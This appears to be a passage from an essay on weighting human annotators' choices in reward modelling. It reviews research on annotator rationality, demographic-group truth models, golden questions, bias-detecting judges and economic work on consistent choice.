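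But the rule adds up abilities rather than counting people. Suppose each of the five picks x only 62% of the time, while each of the three picks y 95% of the time. Then β × gap is 0.5 for each of the five and −3 for each of the three, so the totals are 2.5 for x and 9 for y. The abilities can only sum to one if y has the higher score, so the five get negative abilities and the rule counts their votes for x as votes for y. A consistent minority can also outvote an inconsistent majority in a pooled fit, but there the majority's votes are not reversed.

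### A separate truth for each known group

If assuming a single hidden answer causes the problem, an obvious repair is to allow more than one. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each question a separate true answer for every group of annotators. It assumes the developer already knows who belongs to which group. On each question, an annotator either gives their own group's true answer or "spams", meaning they respond from personal habit regardless of the question. Competence is the share of questions on which they don't spam. Annotators therefore lose competence by departing from their own group rather than from everybody.

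The researchers first tried this on 150 simulated annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five annotations. The researchers varied the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of spam from 0 to 25%. As disagreement rose, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods recovered fewer of the minority's true answers. NUTMEG recovered most of them, without getting noticeably worse on the majority's.

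Its estimates of annotators' competence were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the single-truth method it extends. Ivey and colleagues warn that developers who rely on single-truth methods may mistake good annotators who disagree for poor ones.

NUTMEG needs more data to recover the answers of smaller groups. With five annotations per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of the items have no minority annotator. In a second simulation, a group that made up 30% of the pool needed five annotations per item for NUTMEG to recover 92% of its answers, while a group of 10% needed more than fifteen. Collecting more labels from everybody is wasteful, and the researchers recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead.

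Results on real labels were mixed. The researchers used ratings of how polite and how offensive texts are, together with the annotators' gender, age, race and education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's spread of answers better than classifiers trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on the raw annotations. For offensiveness, the difference was not significant. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that people in the same group often disagreed, for instance over whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word is offensive.

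This second result points to NUTMEG's most important assumption, that members of a group who make an effort all give the same answer. If the developer knew who wanted detail and who wanted brevity, the method should rate the three as highly competent. But few projects record this preference, and if the three are spread evenly across the recorded age and gender categories, each will again look like a careless member of a group that wants detail.

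### Groups inferred from agreement

The labels may be enough to identify the groups without a questionnaire. In the example, the three agree with one another on every pair, any two of the five agree 82% of the time, and members of different groups agree 58% of the time. Someone clicking at random would agree with everyone about half the time. Agreement between individuals therefore distinguishes a coherent minority from a random clicker, which average agreement with the consensus does not.

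Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, build on this. They compute an agreement score for each pair of annotators from the items both have labelled. The score is corrected for chance or, where an item can have several labels, based on how much the two sets of labels overlap. They convert the scores into distances and use these to group the annotators into clusters, usually three. Each cluster's label for an item is the one most of its members chose. A classifier then learns to predict each cluster's labels separately, and a vote among the clusters decides the final prediction.

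They tested the method on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 40 datasets covering 18 languages. Clustering only applies where a dataset has more annotators than labels per item. In most of those cases, the method did better than both training on majority labels and training one model per annotator. The gains were large in some datasets and absent in others. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, the score (averaged over classes, with 100 being perfect) rose from 23.5 with majority labels to 51.4 with one model per cluster. For emotions in Hausa, it fell from 69.0 to 66.0.

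These scores measure how well the final prediction matches the majority's label. They are good evidence that clustering uses uneven data efficiently, since some annotators had contributed too few labels to train a model of their own. A system that followed a minority more often would have scored worse, so the scores are not evidence that minority views had more effect on the outcome.

Clustering also makes a person's influence depend on how many others share their pattern of answers, which has little to do with reliability. In the Pidgin data, the largest cluster supplied 9,736 labels and the smallest 1,266, yet each cluster has one of the three votes.

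A more basic difficulty is that agreement among dissenters shows only that they have something in common. Clustering can distinguish coherent disagreement from random error, but it can't distinguish it from a shared habit, such as picking the shorter answer without reading either one.

### Asking the people concerned

For some questions, there is reason to listen to a particular group regardless of anyone's estimated accuracy. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of a group targeted by a text are well placed to judge whether it is offensive to them, because the harm would fall on them and they are likely to know most about it. They may be a small part of the annotator pool, so the majority can easily outvote them.

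Their system has two parts. One predicts how a given annotator would rate a text from 0 to 4, using the text, the annotator's demographic details and a short survey about their experience online. The other predicts which group the text targets. Together, they estimate how members of that group would rate it.

The average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.69 points, down from 0.88 for a model given no information about the annotators. The error in predicting the average rating by members of the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The part that identifies the target was weaker. On 100 texts that the researchers labelled by hand, it identified the groups exactly right 58% of the time and at least partly right 81%.

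A model given only an annotator's race, their view of whether toxic posts are a problem, and which social media they used did about as well as one given the full demographic profile. Needing less personal information eases a privacy problem that every group-based method shares.

The approach is based on whose judgment is relevant rather than who is competent, and it determines relevance by an argument about harm instead of a statistic. That makes the choice easy to see and dispute. But the argument applies only when a text has a target, and nobody has such special standing on how long an answer about necklaces should be. The system also doesn't separate error from disagreement within a group. Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as having one opinion and suggest flagging a text for human attention when the group's members are predicted to disagree.

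### Test questions with known answers

Developers can also write part of an answer key. They mix in some golden questions, whose answers they already know, and judge annotators by those alone. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for golden questions in data used to train language models. The answer must be close to certain, because developers can't tell who was careful from a question on which careful people disagree. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will recognise it and make an effort only there.

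The researchers treat an annotator's consistency as a level of effort that the annotator chooses, and suppose that the company pays a bonus to those who pass the test. Annotators who know the passing threshold have a reason to do just enough to meet it, which always keeps them near the threshold, where luck affects who passes. The randomness in who passes therefore shrinks slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of test questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially for people with a fixed level of effort. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred test questions.

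To find suitable questions, they scored a dataset with an existing reward model and took the pairs where its predictions were most certain. In most of six public datasets, human labels matched the model's predictions on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They then tested 90 people on a crowdsourcing site, using either these questions or obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". With both kinds of check, people who passed every one were more accurate on the other questions than people who failed at least one, but the difference was larger with the questions chosen using the reward model.

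Golden questions could have measured care without penalising the three dissenters for their different standard, if the developer had drawn the questions only from pairs on which both standards favour the same answer. Each of the three would then have scored 100%, and each of the five 90%.

Whether it works this way depends on how the developer picks the questions. A reward model's certainty is a doubtful guide, since Zhang and colleagues found that reward models can favour one response about as strongly in disputed pairs as in undisputed ones. A sizeable minority may sincerely disagree with the model's choice on a pair where it is certain, and using that pair as a golden question would penalise them for it. The researchers recommend that human experts check the candidate questions, which helps if the experts consider whether reasonable people could disagree, and not only which answer they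 would choose themselves.

Questions with near-certain answers are easy to find where one response contains a false statement, a sum that doesn't add up or a program that fails to run, or ignores a plain instruction. For poems, jokes, tone and moral advice, such questions exist only at the extremes, for example when one of the two responses is gibberish. Passing a test like that shows that a person reads what they are given, but, like calibration on an assigned reward, it is weak evidence of their β when they compare two good poems.

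### Selecting annotators before they begin

Developers often make the strongest use of estimated competence before they collect any training data. When OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, its researchers gave candidates a screening test. They measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank several answers to a request, and set a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. They also graded answers the candidates wrote, and asked candidates how well they could recognise sensitive content about different groups.

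In a test like this, the researchers' own judgments are the answer key. If they had wanted detailed answers, the three people who preferred brevity would have agreed with them on 60% of the pairs and missed the cutoff, while the other five would have passed with 90%. If they had wanted brief answers, the three would have passed with a perfect score and the five would have failed with 58%. The same eight people, with the same habits and error rates, would have produced two quite different reward models.

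Later practice seems to have remained informal in places. Liu, Cai and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, wrote in 2025 that the current system relies on "an honor code or some cumbersome expert-based checking". Expert checking makes sense for medical or legal questions, where a layperson may miss a dangerous mistake. But a doctor qualified to judge whether a dose is safe also has preferences about tone, length and how much to tell a worried patient, and a single label on a pair of answers reflects both the safety judgment and these preferences.

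Selection by expertise or agreement sets b = 0 for everyone who fails, as does an exclusion threshold applied halfway through a project. People whom am-ELO excludes have already voted, so an outsider can refit the ranking with their votes included and see what changes. But a candidate who fails the screening test never provides any labels, so no later reweighting can add their preferences to the reward.

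## Deciding which choices are biased

Competence estimates and screening tests apply to people, but a developer can also correct or discount individual choices in the data that seem to come from a bias. Someone must then decide which choices express a person's values and which depart from them.

Random error makes choices less informative, but they still tend to favour the option the person values more. Bias can make them favour the other option. Suppose an annotator values the short answer about necklaces half a unit more than the long one, but long answers seem to show more effort, which adds a full unit to their appeal. At β = 1, the annotator picks the long answer with probability σ(−0.5 + 1), or 62%.

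A learner that allows only for random error will misread this. Suppose it starts with even odds between two candidates, "long is better by 0.5" and "short is better by 0.5". After 100 labels that split 62 to 38, the odds are more than 160,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong candidate. With b = 0.1 they would be only about 3 to 1, but they would rise again with more labels, and no positive b would make the learner favour the short answer.

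A learner that knows about the bias subtracts the extra unit and concludes that the annotator prefers the short answer. But another annotator, who simply enjoys detail and values the long answer 0.5 more, also picks it 62% of the time. The same correction would lead the learner to conclude, wrongly, that this person prefers the short answer too.

### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is. They divide a person into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, error and bias. A planner and reward function fit the person when p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every possible situation.

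Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π regardless. Less artificial pairs cause trouble too. If an annotator picks the short answer 73% of the time, both of these descriptions fit:

- The annotator values the short answer more by one unit, and β = 1.
- The annotator values the long answer more by one unit, and β = −1, so they tend to pick what they value less.

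The product of β and the gap is +1 in both cases. The learner could infer which answer the person preferred when only the size of β was unknown, but it can't if β may also be negative. Watching the person in more settings doesn't help, since π already covers every setting.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the winning cards. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but calling is a sensible way to pursue either one given how she judges Bob's hand, so the example needs no perverse planner.

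### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Anyone who has such a description can run the planner on the reward and recover the behaviour, so the description can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

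- The person values nothing, and the planner simply outputs the behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always does what they value most.
- The person disvalues doing exactly what they do, and always does what they value least.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours these pairs at least as much as any sensible account. It also can't distinguish a sensible account from its opposite, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the program.

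The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider complexity measures that count running time as well as code length, and find that the absurd pairs still score well. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs but let in others that are no better.

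They also conjecture that any account people would accept as sensible is much more complex than the absurd ones, but they support this only qualitatively. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many such details. The result about opposite values doesn't depend on this conjecture.

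People work out each other's wishes every day, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that can't be learned from observation alone. The Boltzmann model makes two of these assumptions. One is that β is positive, which rules out the annotator who picks what they value less. The other is that errors are random, which rules out the bias towards length.

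Another reply is to look at how a person decides as well as what they do. If Alice's decision procedure calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she is probably playing for money. But this only works if we know what each part of the procedure represents, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

Deciding which choices are biased is difficult in practice because people make different normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles. Almost everyone would accept that β is positive, but there is much more room to disagree about whether a liking for long answers is a bias or a taste. How a learner classifies it will reflect its designer's background.

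### When a bias helps the learner

Bias can be useful for value learning if the designer's assumptions are correct. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known rewards and biases because, they explain, researchers can't assign a real person a bias and don't know that person's true reward.

In one experiment, researchers generated 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions per state. The learner watched up to 30 actions and updated its beliefs about 64 candidate reward functions. Some simulated people were short-sighted, some were optimistic or pessimistic, and some overestimated their control over events. Others chose with Boltzmann noise or had a distorted view of gains and losses. The researchers varied the strength of each tendency and measured the probability the learner gave to the true reward function.

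For every tendency except the distorted view of gains and losses, a learner with the correct model of the person learned more, for at least one strength of the tendency, than it did from a perfectly rational person. With 30 actions, fairly strong optimism was the most informative.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a driving example. A driver who plans well merges and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed, so a learner can't infer that preference from the merge. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't. The learner can therefore infer what the short-sighted driver values from this mistake, provided it knows that they are short-sighted.

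Using the wrong model also greatly hurt the learner's performance. Treating a biased person as merely noisy sometimes left the learner worse off than ignoring the data and keeping its initial beliefs, as in the necklace example. A learner with the right type of bias did better than one using the noisy model, even when its values for the bias's strength were inexact. This is encouraging for designers who know roughly how people go wrong, and consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that adjusting β alone did not help with optimists. But the researchers told the learner which type of bias each simulated person had, whereas a developer with real annotators would have to assume it.

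### A language model as judge of bias

Horter and colleagues give this task to a language model, which scores each choice from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to reflect a cognitive bias. The score then sets the assumed rationality for that one label:

b = σ(k × (θ − score))

where σ is the same logistic curve as before. θ is the score at which b equals one half, and k determines how sharply b falls as the score rises past θ. The researchers chose both by testing values on validation data. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, which makes the formula behave almost like a switch. A score of 0.3 gives b = 0.95, and a score of 0.5 gives b = 0.05.

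The researchers used two collections of questions designed to provoke biases. The smaller, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases, after they removed those about stereotypes. For each question, they paired the correct or least biased answer with one a biased person would give.

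The researchers generated the labels themselves, without human annotators. By default, every question had three labels for the biased answer and one for the unbiased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave the unbiased answer on held-out CogBias questions.

| Labels for the biased and unbiased answers | b = 1 for every label | b set by the judge |
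|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any fine-tuning, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. At the default ratio, fixing b at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did about as badly as b = 1, as the pooled model predicts for any shared b. Random values of b did no better.

A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the judge's weights. On BRU, Mistral reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed and random values. This was 8.3 points higher than before fine-tuning, but the improvement was not statistically significant because there were only 21 test questions. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, barely changed after the CogBias training.

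The method works only where the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the CogBias judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed weight. For the four types on which the judge performed close to chance, it rose by one point at most. The judge's scores were inverted on some types, so the researchers needed 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse them.

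### How the judge's opinion enters the reward

Here the weight depends on which answer a person chooses, whereas most weights in earlier sections were assigned to a person and applied to all their choices. If two equally careful annotators disagree about a pair, the one who picks the answer the judge considers biased may get b = 0.05 and the other b = 0.95.

Suppose the judge scores choices of answer x at 0.3 and choices of answer y at 0.5, and annotators choose y three times out of four. With b = 1 for every label, a pooled model puts y ahead by 1.1 units. With the judge's weights, x leads by 2.6 units. If the annotators had chosen by coin toss, x would lead by 3.8. Weights that depend on the answer create a preference even when the labels contain none, whereas a low b for a careless person only reduces that person's influence.

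Horter and colleagues designed the weights this way because an annotator who avoids a common trap gives especially useful evidence, and discounting every label on a tricky question would waste that evidence. When they tested weights based only on how likely a question was to provoke bias, the BRU result was 9.4%, slightly below the 9.9% for b = 1. Weights based only on the chosen answer gave 54.6%.

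This comparison suggests that almost all the improvement comes from the judge's assessment of which answer is biased. On BRU, the judge (a version of ChatGPT) gave the biased answer the higher score 98% of the time. Because the judge was so accurate and the researchers had deliberately made the labels wrong, the experiments can't show what real annotators' choices would add to the judge's assessments.

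### Logical errors and impatience

Relying on a judge is easiest to defend when the question has a right answer. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem as an example. In the problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she was deeply concerned with discrimination. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, but every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable.

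Horter and colleagues say that people's disproportionate liking for immediate rewards, like anchoring and framing effects, can distort the preferences they express. Suppose a user asks what to do with an unexpected $1,000. One answer recommends a holiday this month, and the other saving for retirement. An annotator who picks the holiday may be giving in to an impulse they will regret. Or they may have an ill parent they want to travel with, or think that people save too much. Neither answer contains a false claim, so no calculation can show that the choice was wrong.

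If the judge treats choosing the holiday as a bias, the reward model will score saving higher even if most annotators chose the holiday. Annotators who give more weight to the present would lose influence because of their values, even if they choose consistently.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a strong reply for the Linda problem. But for time preferences, experiments can show that people choose differently when a reward is close, without showing which of the two choices is the mistake.

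A surprising choice may also come from a belief about the assistant. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about the abilities of the system being trained significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. For example, an annotator who expects an assistant to get long calculations wrong might prefer an answer that sends the user to a calculator. A judge that sees only the two answers could mistake this preference for an irrational dislike of detail.

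### Setting choices aside because of how people made them

Economists face the same problem when they use people's choices to assess what is good for them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider someone who picks x over y at the moment of consumption but would have picked y earlier. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation was absent. Others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle which one to trust.

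Asking the person to decide between their two choices doesn't settle which one is biased either. They would have to answer before the moment of consumption, so their answer would be another choice made in advance. Giving it priority would assume that choices made in advance are the unbiased ones, which is what the answer was meant to establish.

Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule therefore does not resolve such conflicts. It ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The rule never overrules a person's choices, but it may leave many pairs of options unranked.

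To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel propose setting aside "suspect" choices, in which the person misunderstood what the options were. The person may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact, or wrongly predicted a choice's consequences. Evidence of a misunderstanding could come from brain research, a simple test of the person's knowledge, or the person's own statement that they had misunderstood. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a suspect choice that conflicts with the same person's choices in situations that aren't suspect.

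One of their examples is American visitors to the United Kingdom, who often look only left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. To learn what these visitors want, we should look at what they do when they pay attention to the traffic.

They also consider keeping only choices that form a coherent pattern. But any behaviour is coherent if we look at a small enough part of it, and they have no general rule for how large the part must be.

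The rule about suspect choices suits annotation well because it concerns how someone chose. If an annotator spends two seconds on a pair that includes a 356-word answer, the label is suspect whichever answer they picked. Survey researchers similarly exclude respondents who fail attention checks. An annotator's answer to the Linda problem would be suspect if a follow-up question showed that they had missed how the two groups overlap. The holiday choice would stand unless there was evidence that the annotator had misread something.

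Setting labels aside on these grounds can still change whose values count. If annotators who work in a hurry also tend to want shorter answers, removing rushed labels makes the reward model favour longer ones. For people with dementia or severe brain injuries, most of whose choices may be suspect, Bernheim and Rangel allow a planner to rely on the choices of otherwise similar people whose decision-making is sound. That may be the best available guide, but it partly replaces the person's own choices with other people's.

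### The objection to an inner rational self

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea that removing errors will reveal what a person really prefers. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, psychology explains only why the agent fails to get what it wants, and nobody explains how the agent came to have consistent preferences.

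In an experiment on coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received a mug and then had the chance to sell it valued it at $7.12. How the experimenters presented the offer seems a poor reason for such a difference, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently.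 Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

The objection doesn't apply to every kind of error. Infante and colleagues accept that when energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, it is reasonable to call paying more a mistake, because the offers can be ranked objectively by price. The Linda problem also has an objective standard, but choosing between a holiday and retirement savings does not.

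They regard Bernheim and Rangel's method as similar to the approach they criticise, because it discards choices made when a person's reasoning was impaired. The criticism seems weaker here, since Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by the choices themselves, without assuming hidden preferences, and their method can leave cake and fruit unranked. It is stronger against Horter and colleagues, who say they assume people have true preferences that bias may obscure, and whose reward model must score every answer.

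*The econ within or the econ above* defends correcting people's preferences without assuming that a flawless reasoner inside each person already holds the right ones. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, an economist can correct someone's preferences by asking what would make them coherent.

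This answers the psychological part of the objection, but coherence alone often allows several corrections. Someone who would pay $3.12 for a mug but want $7.12 to sell it could become coherent by adopting either price, or the average of $5.12. An annotator who picks whichever of two answers appears first is easier to handle. If the developer shows the pair equally often in each order, the model will fit a gap of zero, which is a fair estimate if the annotator has no preference between the answers.

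## Whose choices look inconsistent

Even without bias, people who choose erratically have less influence on a pooled model, whatever they want. This should change which answers rank highest only if those people also tend to have different values from everyone else.

The small-gap formula shows how large the shift is. With one b for everybody and equal numbers of labels, the fitted gap is the average of βᵢ × wᵢ divided by b, where wᵢ is person i's own reward gap. An average of products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Therefore

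w ≈ (mean β / b) × [mean w + Cov(β, w) / mean β]

The factor in front only rescales the gaps. The brackets contain the plain average of people's values plus a shift that depends on the covariance. If the modeller sets each b to the person's true β, the factor in front becomes 1 and β² replaces β inside the brackets.

Suppose 30% of annotators have β = 0.5 and the other 70% have β = 1.5. With a shared b, the minority's share of the influence is (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.5), or 12.5%. With each annotator's b set to their true β, it is 4.5%. These shares matter only if the groups' values differ. Suppose everyone in the minority prefers y by two units and everyone else prefers x by half a unit. The plain average then puts y ahead by 0.25. The covariance adds 0.44 in x's favour, so a pooled model with b = 1.2, the average β, puts x ahead by 0.19.

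The shift can also be written as

correlation between β and w × (standard deviation of β / mean β) × standard deviation of w

If the standard deviation of β is half its mean, a correlation of 0.1 between β and people's values moves the result by 0.05 standard deviations of those values, which would matter only in a close contest. A correlation of 0.5 moves it by a quarter of a standard deviation. Chance can also move the result in a small pool, because even if consistency and values are unrelated in the population, nine annotators will typically show a correlation of about a third in one direction or the other.

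### Income, education, age and sex

Economists have measured more directly than AI researchers which people choose consistently. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) had 1,182 adults from a Dutch online panel designed to represent the population make 25 decisions each. In each decision, the participant divided points between two accounts, and points usually cost more in one account than in the other. At the end, a computer randomly picked one decision and one of its two accounts, and the participant received €0.25 per point in that account.

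No single division is correct, since a cautious person will split the points evenly and a bolder one will favour the cheaper account. But a person's choices can contradict each other. Someone might choose division A when B was also available, and later choose B although A would have cost less. The consistency score measures how much the researchers would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove all such contradictions, with a score of 1 meaning there were none.

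The average score was 0.881. Silverman's slides on the same experiment, *Decisionmaking Quality* (2015), report a standard deviation of 0.141. A quarter of participants scored at least 0.998, and a tenth scored 0.676 or less. The table compares groups in percentage points, with the other recorded characteristics held constant. The stricter score also counts putting fewer points in the cheaper account as an error, because both accounts were equally likely to pay out.

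| Comparison | Consistency score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | −2.4 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| 65 and over against under 35 | −5.1 | −8.1 |
| High against low education | +2.6 | +6.0 |
| Highest against lowest income bracket | +3.3 | +1.7 (not significant) |

These differences are modest. The largest gap on the ordinary score, for age, is about a third of a standard deviation. Together, the recorded characteristics explain 6.8% of the variation in that score, so a developer who guessed an individual's consistency from their age or education would often be wrong. The ranking of groups also depends on the definition of an error. Under the stricter score, the gaps for sex and income are no longer statistically significant, while those for age and education grow.

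Scores also depend on who takes part and in what setting. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley averaged 0.954, although they made 50 decisions, which gave them more chances to contradict themselves.

In the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014, Choi and colleagues report that a consistency score one standard deviation higher is associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth. The score is for the person who manages the household's finances, and the comparison holds income, education and occupation constant. They take this as evidence that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions. If annotators resemble these households, giving consistent people more weight would also tend to give wealthier people more weight.

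The study also gives a rough idea of the covariance with one value, people's attitude to risk. Choi and colleagues measured this by the share of points each person put in the cheaper account. Its correlation with consistency was 0.113, which they describe as effectively uncorrelated. That is small, though unlikely to be chance in a sample this large. If β had the same correlation with risk attitudes, and a standard deviation of half its mean, the pooled result would move by about 0.06 standard deviations. The consistency score isn't β, so this is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

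### How noise can pass for a value

Part of that correlation may come from noise. Someone who clicked at random along the line would put only a little more than half of their points in the cheaper account, and would look cautious however they felt about risk.

*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem in research on intelligence and risk. A common test has 20 rows, each offering a choice between a 50% chance of $300 and a certain sum, which rises from $0 to $190. The gamble is worth $150 on average, so someone indifferent to risk takes it in the first 15 rows. Someone choosing at random takes it in about ten rows, and the test classifies them as risk-averse. If the certain sum were worth more than the gamble in most rows, the same random choices would make the person look fond of risk.

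A meta-analysis of 62 results from 30 studies, with 18,422 participants, found no credible association between cognitive ability and risk aversion, and concluded that the design of the tests could explain the apparent associations. In one of the studies, 893 people completed two lists of choices that were unbalanced in opposite directions. Those with lower cognitive ability chose randomly more often, and they looked risk-averse on one list and risk-seeking on the other. An earlier meta-analysis covering more kinds of task did find a weak association for gambles over gains.

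The link between ability and consistency is better supported, though also modest. In another of the data sets, about 6% of 672 students switched back and forth between the gamble and the certain sum as they went down the list. This switching correlated at −0.21 with the number of puzzles students solved on an intelligence test.

The evidence is fairly reassuring for attitudes to risk. If error-prone people want about the same amount of risk as everyone else, giving them less influence won't move the average much. This evidence is little help in judging preferences about length, tone, religion or politeness, where the people who make more errors might well want different things.

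The same misreading can occur when people compare AI answers. If two groups prefer short answers equally strongly, the noisier group picks them less often and so seems to care less about brevity. Measuring values without accounting for noise can therefore show a relationship between consistency and values where there is none.

### Why careful people can look erratic

Health economists often ask people to choose between hypothetical treatments or states of health, and public bodies use the results to decide which services to fund. Several studies let the amount of noise vary between respondents. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a survey in eight European countries, gave each respondent a separate scale parameter, which researchers often interpret as a measure of how consistently that person chooses.

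In *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, Nguyen, Jokimäki and colleagues (2021) asked 1,005 Finnish adults to imagine caring for someone who needed daily help. The adults made 32,160 choices about which aspects of a carer's life were best and worst. The researchers tested whether noise in these choices varied with age, gender, education, health, housing, experience of care and the time a person took. They first allowed tastes to differ between groups, so that a difference in values was less likely to show up as a difference in noise. As with any scale estimate, a difference in taste that they hadn't modelled could still show up as noise.

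Some answers were noisy, perhaps because respondents found the task difficult. Only 58% said they could put themselves in the imaginary situations all of the time, and 18% said they had understood only some of the situations or none. This difficulty may have little to do with how firmly people hold their values.

Of the explanations for inconsistent choices, inattention best fits the usual picture of a careless annotator. Xu and Jurgens mention annotators who tire, settle for the first acceptable answer, or choose labels to maximise their pay. Nguyen and colleagues compared the first four tasks with the last four because respondents might tire or become more consistent with practice. If a person's consistency changes within half an hour, using one β for that person is an approximation.

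Language and interface problems can produce the same pattern in someone who is trying hard. An annotator reading in a second language may judge facts well and tone poorly, so their β would differ between questions. Unclear guidelines have a similar effect, and Xu and Jurgens report that finer rating scales increase variability. A developer can test for these causes by translating the text or simplifying the screen and checking whether contradictions become rarer. *Guidance or Misdirection?*, a study of choices about medical treatment, uses a related design to separate two possible effects of feedback, making people's choices more consistent and changing what they want.

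Some comparisons, such as Si's example of health insurance plans, are hard even in a person's first language and on a clear screen, so people may contradict themselves about a choice that matters a great deal to them.

Near-indifference looks similar but has the opposite meaning. Suppose two people with β = 1 see the same pair of answers twice. The first prefers the short answer by two units and will contradict themselves about 21% of the time, while the second prefers it by 0.2 units and will do so about half the time. They are equally careful, but the question matters less to the second person. A test that repeats questions about length will therefore make people who don't care about length look erratic, and a test about politeness might rank the same people in reverse.

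Others may look inconsistent because they care a lot and are torn. An annotator who values both honesty and kindness might favour the blunt answer on Monday and the gentle one on Friday without misreading either answer. Choi and colleagues note that choices can violate their consistency condition when something that affects a person's preferences changes between decisions. A single fixed reward then describes the person poorly, and the contradiction is evidence that their values conflict.

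A model can also create noise by leaving out features that people respond to, as with the annotator who has a nickel allergy. Combining labels can have the same effect. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase. Most of the people who label one sentence find the phrase offensive, and most of those who label the other do not. Majority voting then produces inconsistent labels, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

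### Removing people who fail a test

Researchers often delete answers that seem irrational. In *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, Lancsar and Louviere describe two kinds of response that health economists had deleted. Some failed a test of whether people prefer more of a good thing to less. Others seemed to follow one attribute, such as waiting time, regardless of everything else. Lancsar and Louviere argue that deleting such responses may be inappropriate, and they ask in their subtitle whether it amounts to "investigating or imposing preferences".

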